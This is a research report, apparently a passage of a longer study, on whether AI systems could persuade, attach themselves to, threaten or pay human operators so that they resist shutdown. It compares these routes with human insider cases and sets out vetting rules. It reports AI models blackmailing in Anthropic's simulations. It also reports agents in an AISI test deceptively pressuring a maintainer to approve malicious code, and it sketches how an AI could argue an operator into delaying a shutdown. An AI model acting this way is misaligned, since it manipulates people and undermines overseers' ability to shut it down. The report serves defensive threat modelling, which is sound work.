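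Two-thirds of the spies since 1990 volunteered, and 80 percent received no payment. Some of the unpaid spies probably hoped for money but were caught before they received any. Even so, the figures don't fit a pattern of foreign agents finding officials in debt and bribing them. They also limit how large a role blackmail could have played, since volunteers usually aren't acting under threat, at least at first.

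Divided loyalties, meaning attachment to another country, to family abroad or to a cause, became a more common motive over the same period. Secrecy News noted in its summary of the study that 65 percent of the spies were born in the United States, which weakens the case for stricter screening of people with foreign ties.

Individual cases show how much the motives differ:

| Spy | Position | Main motive |
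|---|---|---|
| John Walker | Navy communications specialist | Money |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer | Money |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI analyst | Money, status and the thrill of spying |
| Ana Montes | Defense intelligence analyst | Ideology |
| Clayton Lonetree | Marine guard at the Moscow embassy | Attachment to a woman who worked with the KGB |

Lonetree's case is the closest parallel to an emotional attachment that an AI system might cultivate. He fell in love with a Soviet employee of the embassy, who introduced him to a KGB officer, and he began passing on information. A credit check would not have revealed anything that explained his actions. He confessed voluntarily in 1986.

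A recent case shows that working in security does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy either. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. He had held a top secret clearance since 2019. Prosecutors said he had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government because he disagreed with the Trump administration. The FBI had received a tip about the offer and had an agent pose as an official of that government.

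### Edward Snowden and the NSA's new controls

Edward Snowden had a job much like some of those at an AI facility. He was a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency in Hawaii, which gave him wide access to files that other people used. In 2013 he copied a large number of classified documents and gave them to journalists. The agency learned what he had done after he left the country.

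Snowden held a top secret clearance, and a private company had reinvestigated him in 2011. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2013 that a government review had found the reinvestigation inadequate. The investigators had not properly followed up a past security violation, and had obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. A better check might have raised questions, but it may not have kept him out, because his objection to government surveillance was a matter of belief and he had no obvious debts or criminal record.

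Snowden also exploited a colleague's trust. According to an NSA memo to Congress, he asked a civilian employee to type his own password at Snowden's computer, and captured it when the employee did so. The employee did not know that Snowden meant to disclose classified material. He lost his clearance and resigned.

Snowden said he acted because the public had a right to know about unlawful surveillance, and in 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that one of the programs he exposed was illegal. His case shows how a vetted employee can come to believe that breaking the rules is a duty. A persuasive AI system would probably try to create the same belief.

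The NSA responded mainly by tightening access. It began requiring two people for certain system administrator work and for entry to its data centers and machine rooms. It also made administrator logins more secure and planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90 percent by automating much of their work.

In a 2016 audit, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had introduced the two-person controls but did not consistently lock its server racks. The agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access, and it had no reliable count of how many it had started with. The same year, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades.

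An AI facility could copy the two-person controls and the locked racks. Replacing administrators with software would make less sense there, because the law would be meant to keep people in control of the machines.

### Bribes offered to technical staff

Criminals also try to buy access to companies, and some recent cases record exactly what they offered.

In 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov used WhatsApp to contact an employee of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. He then flew to the United States and took the employee and some friends to Lake Tahoe. After that, he asked the employee to put malicious software on the company's network so that Kriuchkov's associates could steal data and demand a ransom. He offered $500,000, and later $1 million.

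The employee told Tesla, which went to the FBI, and agents recorded the later meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to the ten months he had already spent in custody. The plan failed because the employee reported it early and the company took the report seriously. Nothing in the case suggests that Tesla had predicted, when it hired the employee, that he would do so.

Far smaller bribes worked at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. Criminals paid customer support contractors outside the United States to copy customers' personal information, then used it to trick customers into handing over their money. A lawsuit alleges that one contractor in India received $200 for each photograph of her screen. Coinbase said the breach affected 69,461 people. In May 2025 the criminals demanded $20 million to keep the data private. The company refused, offered the same sum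 as a reward for information about them, and estimated that the breach would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

Coinbase had noticed some contractors looking at data they didn't need and dismissed them, but the contractors had already copied it. Unlike Kriuchkov, the criminals could keep asking until somebody said yes, because many people had access to the data they wanted. An AI facility with 30 technicians who can each override a shutdown has the same weakness.

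In July 2025, police in São Paulo, Brazil, arrested a technician at C&M Software, a company that connects banks to the country's instant payment system. According to the police, he had sold his login to thieves for 5,000 reais and then carried out their instructions on the company's systems for another 10,000, about $2,800 in total. The thieves used his access to steal at least 541 million reais from one financial institution.

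These sums give little support to the idea that high pay or a careful credit check would be enough to prevent such cases. One employee turned down $1 million, and another allegedly sold his access for less than the price of a used car. The criminals based their offers more on how they judged the person than on the damage he could do.

An inducement can also be a respectable-looking job offer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account. Meanwhile, a Chinese startup offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, according to his indictment. Google began to investigate after he presented himself at a conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While he was on one of his trips to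 China, a colleague had scanned his badge at the entrance of a Google building so that he would appear to be at work.

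## Evidence that AI systems can persuade, pressure or pay people

In the cases of bribery, blackmail and recruitment described so far, the outsider was always a person. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can do the same. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on paid volunteers, which show how much an AI can influence people but require very little of them. A few events outside the laboratory have involved people who had not agreed to be tested.

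### Persuasion compared with skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between AI and skilled humans. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

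In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched them with an AI system or a human persuader for a text conversation, without telling them which it was. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared the change in rating with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

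The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Four of the debaters were world champions, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. To give the experts a fair chance, the researchers let the debaters choose the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000.

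The table shows the average shift each group produced, in points on the 100-point scale, and how much further the AI systems moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
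| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human persuader. The coached debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance, after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

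The AI's advantage seems to come from writing more and replying faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. It was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, which would concern the manager of an AI facility.

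Participants changed their opinions more in conversations that contained more factual claims, and the total number of claims predicted the size of the change better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. An operator who receives a long technical case for delaying a shutdown might also struggle to identify false claims, and might have less time to check them.

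Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An outsider would probably have to keep up contact to change an operator's loyalties permanently, but not to make the operator hesitate on a single night.

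*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models were 41 and 52 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a single written message. An operator who replies to a stranger's message is therefore probably more likely to be persuaded than one who reads it and deletes it.

### From opinions to actions

An operator can change their mind about a shutdown rule and still obey it, so what people do matters more than what they say they believe. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. People who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a control group did, while people who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers offered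 participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Many of the same researchers also tested whether an AI could persuade people to sign petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults, who chatted with an AI for an average of seven minutes. Participants could then sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

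Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first petition study, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Filling a conversation with information was effective at changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Trials that measure only opinions may therefore be a poor guide to what an operator would do.

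The petition studies also showed that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while behavior changed mainly among people who already did. At an AI facility, the operator most at risk may be one who already thinks the shutdown rule is foolish and needs little persuasion to act on that belief. Monitoring for changes in belief might miss this operator, whose beliefs would not have changed.

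AI persuasion can also affect shopping decisions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people each chose one of five books. If they had chosen at random, 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book. Between 22.4 and 61.1 percent did so, depending on the experimental condition.

### How close this comes to breaking a duty

All of these acts are cheap and legal, and most people would approve of them. People don't break a promise or risk an investigation by donating to Save the Children or choosing a book. But an operator who ignored a shutdown order would go against their training and risk their job, possibly with colleagues watching.

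People seem to resist more when a request looks improper, even if little money is at stake. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had an AI agent ask some participants to donate to charity and others to hand over money for no stated cause. After adjusting for differences between participants, the odds of success were about 85 percent lower when the agent gave no cause. This offers some reassurance that an operator would resist an AI that asked them outright to betray their employer.

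A capable system would have little reason to ask in those terms. It could call the order a mistake, or claim that an abrupt shutdown would damage equipment and that waiting ten more minutes would be safer. The operator would then believe they were doing the job well. Granting such a request takes almost no effort, so it is more like signing a petition than stealing fuel. The trials are probably a better guide to small omissions of this kind than to deliberate sabotage.

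Averages can also mislead because an outsider may need only one person to give in. Suppose a facility has 30 technicians who can each override a shutdown, and each has a 1 percent chance of giving in to a well-prepared approach. If their decisions are independent, an outsider who approaches all 30 has about a 26 percent chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − 0.99^30). The 1 percent figure is illustrative, since the trials don't measure how many people would break a serious rule.

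Some features of the experiments may overstate how persuasive AI would be in practice. Participants had agreed to take part and were paid to keep talking, whereas an operator can end the conversation. Everyone talked to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. An operator who gets a strange message at midnight may also call a colleague, a habit that none of the participants had.

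### People who expect to be persuaded

Facility staff would presumably know that someone might try to manipulate them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested how much that knowledge helps. Before a political conversation with an AI, they showed some participants a short notice explaining that a language model can be set up to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice roughly halved the change in participants' views.

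A more specific notice that revealed the position the AI would argue for worked no better than the general one. The result is encouraging but somewhat fragile. The general notice's effect fell just short of statistical significance in the smaller experiment, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants also read the notice immediately before the conversation, and a technician who was warned in a training course months earlier may not remember the warning when a persuasive message arrives.

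Warning people that an AI may be trying to manipulate them also seems to help more than telling them it is an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect.

A smaller study found a similar benefit from training people. Fan and colleagues gave 141 people an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model being trained, and showed 133 others a video on the history of AI. Each participant then faced a charity appeal, the request for money with no cause, or a hotel booking service that promoted certain hotels. The tutorial group's odds of being persuaded were 42 percent lower. The study had only 274 participants, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 65 percent.

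A study of consultants comes closer than either experiment to testing people whose job is to check an AI. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes research on 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. GPT-4 defended its answer more intensely the harder they pushed, even when the answer was wrong. When they questioned its recommendation, it produced more statistics in support. When they pressed further, its replies contained apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion.

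The researchers had given the consultants a business problem rather than a persuasion contest, so this is evidence that a model can argue people out of their doubts during ordinary work. The evidence is limited because the main finding is about how GPT-4 argued, not how often the consultants gave in, and GPT-4 is several generations old. But operators who doubt an AI's explanation are usually advised to question it, and here GPT-4 responded to questioning with more persuasion, so checking the claim against another source would have been safer.

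### Weeks of contact and emotional attachment

Recruiters often build a relationship over time, which a single conversation models poorly. Clayton Lonetree, the Marine guard in Moscow, fell in love before anyone asked him for information. An AI system that an operator talks to every evening would also have the chance to build attachment before making a request, and researchers have only begun to study such prolonged contact.

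Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that could help answer this question. Over four weeks, each of 770 Italian adults discussed a single subject, such as climate change or math anxiety, with one of four AI models and reported how persuasive they found each session.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomized trials with 3,534 people. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of AI models to vary how strongly they sought a relationship with the user, then had people use them over four weeks. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking models less over time, but they showed growing signs of attachment and more desire for future AI companionship. They also came to see the AI more as a friend than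 as a tool, and their beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious shifted.

Users became most attached to models that were moderately relationship-seeking, and less attached to the most insistent ones, so a colleague looking over an operator's shoulder might see nothing unusual in the chat. Despite this attachment, the trials found no discernible benefit to users' mental or social well-being.

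Serious dependence seems to affect a minority. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), which also followed people over several weeks, found that 22 participants (14.8 percent) reported at least one of five symptoms of dependence on AI at the end of the study. On average, participants disagreed that they had these symptoms. In a workforce of 30, the same proportion would be four or five people, although operators who use chatbots only for work might form weaker attachments.

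*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) asked people how strongly they agreed that they could not bear to lose access to the chatbot. Someone who strongly agreed would be a poor choice of operator to shut it down, although their answer does not show that they would refuse an order to do so.

Attachment to a chatbot can also make its advice more convincing. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) used interviews and chat records from users of companion chatbots, and found that people who depended on a companion for support came to treat its judgments as reliable.

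The best-known employee to take a model's side is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested an unreleased chatbot called LaMDA. In June 2022 he said publicly that LaMDA was sentient and published conversations with it. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him the next month. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

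Lemoine's conduct shows that a technically skilled employee can put what he sees as a model's interests ahead of his employer's rules. As far as is known, nobody set LaMDA up to recruit him, and he acted in the open, unlike a covert insider. If Google's account is right, well under one employee in a hundred reacted this way. But LaMDA was much weaker than current systems, and a large AI facility could have enough staff to include someone like Lemoine.

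### Threats and pressure

Experiments on coercion test whether an AI system will make a threat, not whether people will give in to it, because no ethics board would let researchers blackmail volunteers. The best known is a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of Anthropic's account of the study.

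Anthropic placed AI models in simulated situations where they had considerable autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. In the blackmail scenario, a model had a chance to prevent an imminent event. Models from every major developer in the study showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage. In extreme scenarios, some took actions that could have led to a death. Anthropic attributed the behavior to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not to confusion or error.

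The company also said it knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. A scenario that makes blackmail an available solution may produce behavior that would be rare elsewhere, and blackmail in some runs doesn't show how often a model would threaten a real operator. The people threatened were fictional, so the study doesn't show whether a real person would comply.

Human cases supply some of the missing evidence. The Northern Bank managers complied when robbers held their families hostage, and a threat could work just as well if an AI wrote it. An AI system with access to an operator's messages could threaten to release them without anyone's help. It would still need human accomplices for the gravest threats, such as holding a family hostage.

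An AI agent put pressure on a real person in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times on seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 used deception to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm.

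The agent deceived people to finish its task, though nobody had told it to. AISI had made such behavior easier by giving the agents open access to the internet, switching off some safety filters and not instructing them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

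Even with those caveats, the maintainer was in much the same position as an AI facility operator, because the system needed their approval and they were free to withhold it. The agent used deception and social pressure but didn't threaten to expose or hurt anyone, so the incident is better evidence about persuasion than about blackmail. One refusal can't show how often others would refuse. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

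Later tests suggest that the behavior is not limited to one model. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that AISI built a test for this behavior on a simulated internet, where OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra showed a similar tendency to deceive people.

### Payment

To bribe an operator, an AI system would need money, a way to deliver it and somebody willing to take it. The website RentAHuman offers a way to deliver the money. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the site lets AI agents hire people for jobs that software cannot do, such as making deliveries, taking photographs or attending an event. Workers list their skills and hourly rates and receive cryptocurrency when they finish. The site's creator built it in a day and a half, and its two founders launched it on February 1, 2026.

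Independent accounts from the site's early days suggest that very little money changed hands. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter described offering his services for two days and earning nothing. The site claimed more than 70,000 registered workers, but Landes wrote in *Rent-a-Human* that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. One job, which offered $40 for collecting a package from a post office, attracted 30 applicants but had still not been done.

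The company has since described more substantial business on its page at Y Combinator, the investment firm that backs it, including data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The company says these projects help it learn how agents hire workers and spend money. These are promotional claims from a three-person firm, and they don't establish how much of the hiring an AI does without human direction.

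Even a busy marketplace of this kind would be weak evidence about bribery, because its workers take on open, ordinary errands that breach no duty to anyone. A technician with access to a server hall would be taking a much greater risk and would have to wonder whether the offer was a trap. The $40 job does suggest that plenty of people will answer an advertisement from a machine, and some errands could be harmful without appearing so, such as delivering a device to a facility without knowing its purpose.

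The bigger risk may come from people who act for an AI system or use one to find and approach targets. They would not need an AI that holds its own funds. The criminals who paid Coinbase contractors used ordinary payments and human recruiters, and their scheme would have been essentially the same if an AI had written the messages.

### Which route has the strongest evidence

Persuasion has the strongest evidence by a wide margin. The trials were large and randomized, compared AI with capable humans, and measured some real behavior as well as opinions. Their weakness is that persuading someone to donate £1 is very different from persuading them to breach a duty. Attachment has the next strongest evidence. Randomized trials show that it grows within weeks, but the evidence linking it to misconduct at work comes largely from the Lemoine case.

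The evidence on coercion shows what AI systems will attempt but not how often people comply, though some people do give in to human blackmailers. The evidence on payment is weaker still, because it shows only that AI systems have a way to pay people. Persuasion is better documented partly because researchers can easily get permission to argue with volunteers about housing policy, while permission to threaten or bribe them is very hard to get. The limited evidence on coercion and payment is therefore no reason to think the risk from either is low.

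None of these studies tested people who had passed security vetting and were guarding something. Most participants were online volunteers. The consultants and the software maintainer were closer to the role, but no one had screened them for it. The eight experts Levy and colleagues surveyed disagreed about which settings are most exposed.

The experiments give little sign that any broad group is immune to AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants into 49 overlapping demographic, political and psychological groups, and the AI significantly outperformed the human persuaders in 45 of them. Its lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Vetted operators might resist better than these volunteers because they would know the rules and have more to lose. But nuclear vetting doesn't select for resistance to argument,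 so having passed it is not in itself a reason to expect an operator to do better.

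## What AI companies and governments now require of staff

Nuclear plants follow published rules, so anyone can look up which checks a reactor operator must pass. AI companies write their own rules for staff and publish only short descriptions of them. Laws in the United States and Europe make large AI developers explain how they manage certain risks, but leave much of the detail to the companies. Researchers have proposed stricter vetting, mainly to stop foreign governments from stealing AI models.

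### What the companies disclose

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, has a brief entry on insider threats. OpenAI screens its employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors its systems for unusual activity. The entry doesn't specify what the screening covers, how often OpenAI repeats it or what would disqualify someone. The description could fit anything from a quick search of criminal records to an investigation as thorough as the one reactor operators undergo.

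OpenAI also lists "multi-party approval" among its controls on access to model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI system. With this control, a bribed engineer could not copy the weights alone. The framework mentions access controls and inspections for the buildings that house the computers, but not approval by a second person.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, puts more weight on monitoring. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including worrying behavior by insiders, whether human or AI. The policy's sections on safety plans, risk reports and governance contain no rule on background checks. Anthropic may well do them anyway, since it limits the policy to its most central measures.

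Unlike vetting, searching logs can pick up what people do after they join. But the plan covers AI development, and those logs might not show an operator ignoring an order to cut the power. The AI that reads the logs could also be the system that got the operator to disobey. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem and recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

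Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter than its own commitments. Once AI can do the work of large, top-tier research teams, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access would get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

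Anthropic has also disclosed that ASL-3, the security standard it was using in February 2026, did not cover "sophisticated insiders". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's risk report from that month and gives people who work with a state's intelligence service as an example of such insiders.

Google DeepMind published a new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. According to a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The analysis also found that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

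These documents leave it unclear who vets data center technicians. OpenAI's screening covers its own personnel, but AI companies rent much of their computing from cloud providers. The person who can cut the power may therefore work for a cloud provider, a building owner or a maintenance firm. A nuclear licensee would have to approve each of these workers itself, but an AI company that relies on those firms' checks may not know what the checks included.

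The companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026, and its board approves each change. The NRC, by contrast, has to publish a proposed rule and take public comments. OpenAI has a second safety document, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Abdullahi wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that the bigger test would be whether the framework's next version made recent emergency safeguards permanent.

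### What the laws ask for

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, have nearly the same text. Both require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. According to Delaney and colleagues, neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company therefore has to vet staff only as thoroughly as its plan promises.

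The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models is more specific, although it applies only to companies that sign it. Signatories must protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves. The code asks for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased model weights. These checks don't seem to cover an electrician who can cut the building's power but can't reach the weights.

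Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators much more than these laws require. Companies would describe their background checks for high-risk jobs, report security violations, and estimate how many people have each level of access. They would also state whether they train staff to recognize manipulation and coercion, and whether staff who feel targeted can report it in confidence. An operator receiving threats or persuasive messages from an AI system would need such a channel. Delaney and colleagues would keep most of this information from the public because it could help a malicious insider.

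Congress has considered rules for companies that sell AI to the military. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cite section 1627 of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2026 as an example of how a law could set security requirements for these contractors, including protection against insiders. They list questions such a law would still have to answer, including how to enforce it and how to protect trade secrets.

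In a national security memorandum issued in early June 2026 (NSPM-11), the president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies that choose to take part. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form of help the agencies may give, according to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law.

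### Proposals for stricter vetting

Much of the debate uses a scale of security levels (SL) from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. RAND is an American research organization, and higher levels on its scale are meant to stop stronger attackers. Gekker and colleagues estimate how long AI companies would need to reach the upper levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Time needed |
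|---|---|---|
| SL-3 | Moderately sophisticated | About 1 year |
| SL-4 | Highly sophisticated | 2 to 3 years |
| SL-5 | States with billion-dollar budgets | At least 5 years, with government support |

To reduce the risk from insiders, RAND's report gives priority to limiting the number of people who can reach sensitive systems. In the earlier example, cutting the number of technicians from 30 to ten would lower the chance that at least one gives in from about 26 percent to about 10 percent. However, the report is about theft of the weights, so it does not cover an operator who leaves the power on.

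In one chapter, Gekker and colleagues make the most detailed case for government vetting. They argue that ordinary commercial checks, which typically cover criminal records and past jobs, can't reveal contacts with foreign intelligence or whether someone could be blackmailed. Under their proposal, AI companies would use parts of the security clearance system. Investigators would look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment, work history and social media, and might use a polygraph. The government could issue formal clearances or run narrower investigations without issuing them. Companies would repeat the checks periodically and whenever a person's access changed significantly.

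Their examples support different parts of this plan. North Korean operatives have obtained remote technology jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, so better identity checks should help. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, copied the files after Google hired him, so a better investigation before hiring might have found nothing. His case is a stronger argument for continued monitoring.

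#### How the experts ranked it

Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts to decide which security projects deserve attention. Participants at a workshop rated each project's importance, and seven other experts judged how hard it would be. The researchers then calculated cost-effectiveness:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last part of the formula gives a lower score to projects that others are already pursuing. Government support for background checks scored 0.48. It came eleventh but appears tenth on the published list of cost-effective priorities because the researchers merged three similar projects into one.

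Background checks had an importance score of 24.2, compared with 35.2 for the project in tenth place and 46.9 for the leader, a national strategy to deter attacks on AI. The experts also disagreed about background checks more than about the average project. The highest rating counts for 100 points and the next highest for only 10, so a few experts who give a project the top rating can lift it well above one that everybody considers fairly important.

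The ranking is a small panel's opinion about priorities, but it suggests that these experts do not see vetting as the main way to secure AI, even though they were concerned about theft by foreign states, which clearances are designed to prevent.

#### Other proposals

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American systems of security regulation, including the nuclear one, and outlines four options for AI. Under the strictest, which would need a law from Congress, a regulator would inspect the riskiest developers and penalize violations, and could suspend their operations, much as the NRC can with a reactor. The second option would make security a condition of selling to the federal government, and the third would have the industry certify its own members.

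The fourth option is voluntary cooperation, which could include giving AI companies wider access to government vetting programs. Mitch and colleagues rate it lowest for security and compliance but say it would place no burden on developers. NSPM-11 is closest to this option. Companies that take security least seriously are the most likely to decline voluntary vetting.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centers that train advanced models. It lists capable state attackers and sophisticated insiders as threats, but the gaps and near-term recommendations in its summary concern networks, hardware, stored copies of models and incident response, not staff vetting. Some of the recommendations, such as isolating the network that controls the machines, would still limit what an insider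 could do. The paper assumes that one company owns and uses the whole site, so it does not address whose technicians to vet when a developer rents space.

The SL5 Task Force is working on a standard for the highest RAND level. According to Just Security, the proposed standard would match vetting, monitoring and access controls to the sensitivity of the job.

Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, said in an interview in *Control & Computer Security* (Kelly, 2025) that an organization with a high-risk mission should assume its vetting has failed and look for insiders who are already there. He also thought that parts of the technology industry had not yet developed the security habits their work requires, partly because of the cost and inconvenience.

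### What a private company may lawfully check

An AI company copying the nuclear checks would face legal obstacles that a nuclear plant does not. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act requires plants to fingerprint people with unescorted access and allows the NRC to share the FBI's results with the plants. Private employers have no general right to the FBI's records. Without a similar law, an AI company would usually hire a background-check firm to search court records and other sources, and could miss an arrest in a place the firm didn't search.

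State law may then require the company to reveal what it is investigating. Most leading American AI developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an outside firm investigates a person's character for an employer. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the investigation, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. Just Security cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. Lyons said these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

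The article suggests letting the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state procedures for a narrow set of jobs. Either change would make it easier to investigate a suspected agent without warning them, but could leave an innocent person unable to correct a mistake. The nuclear rules, by contrast, let a rejected applicant see the information behind the decision.

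Federal law also affects the individual checks:

- **Polygraphs.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act lets most private employers use the test only to investigate a specific loss, such as a theft. The company must reasonably suspect the person it asks to take the test, so it couldn't use the polygraph to search for an unknown insider.
- **Credit reports.** The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires written permission, and the employer must give the person a copy before rejecting them because of the report. California also limits credit checks to certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. An engineer who handles model weights would probably qualify, but a technician who only controls the power might not.
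- **Psychological tests.** The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids medical examinations before a job offer, and in 2005 a federal appeals court treated the MMPI as one. After making an offer, an employer may use such a test if everyone entering the same kind of job takes it. Retesting current staff requires a reason related to the job and the needs of the business. The nuclear industry can point to a federal rule that requires reassessment, while an AI company would have to defend the practice itself.
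- **National origin and citizenship.** Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from rejecting people because of their national origin. Immigration law separately protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from rejection over citizenship. Both laws have exceptions for certain requirements that the government imposes, but a company can't use them just because it would feel safer with American-born staff.

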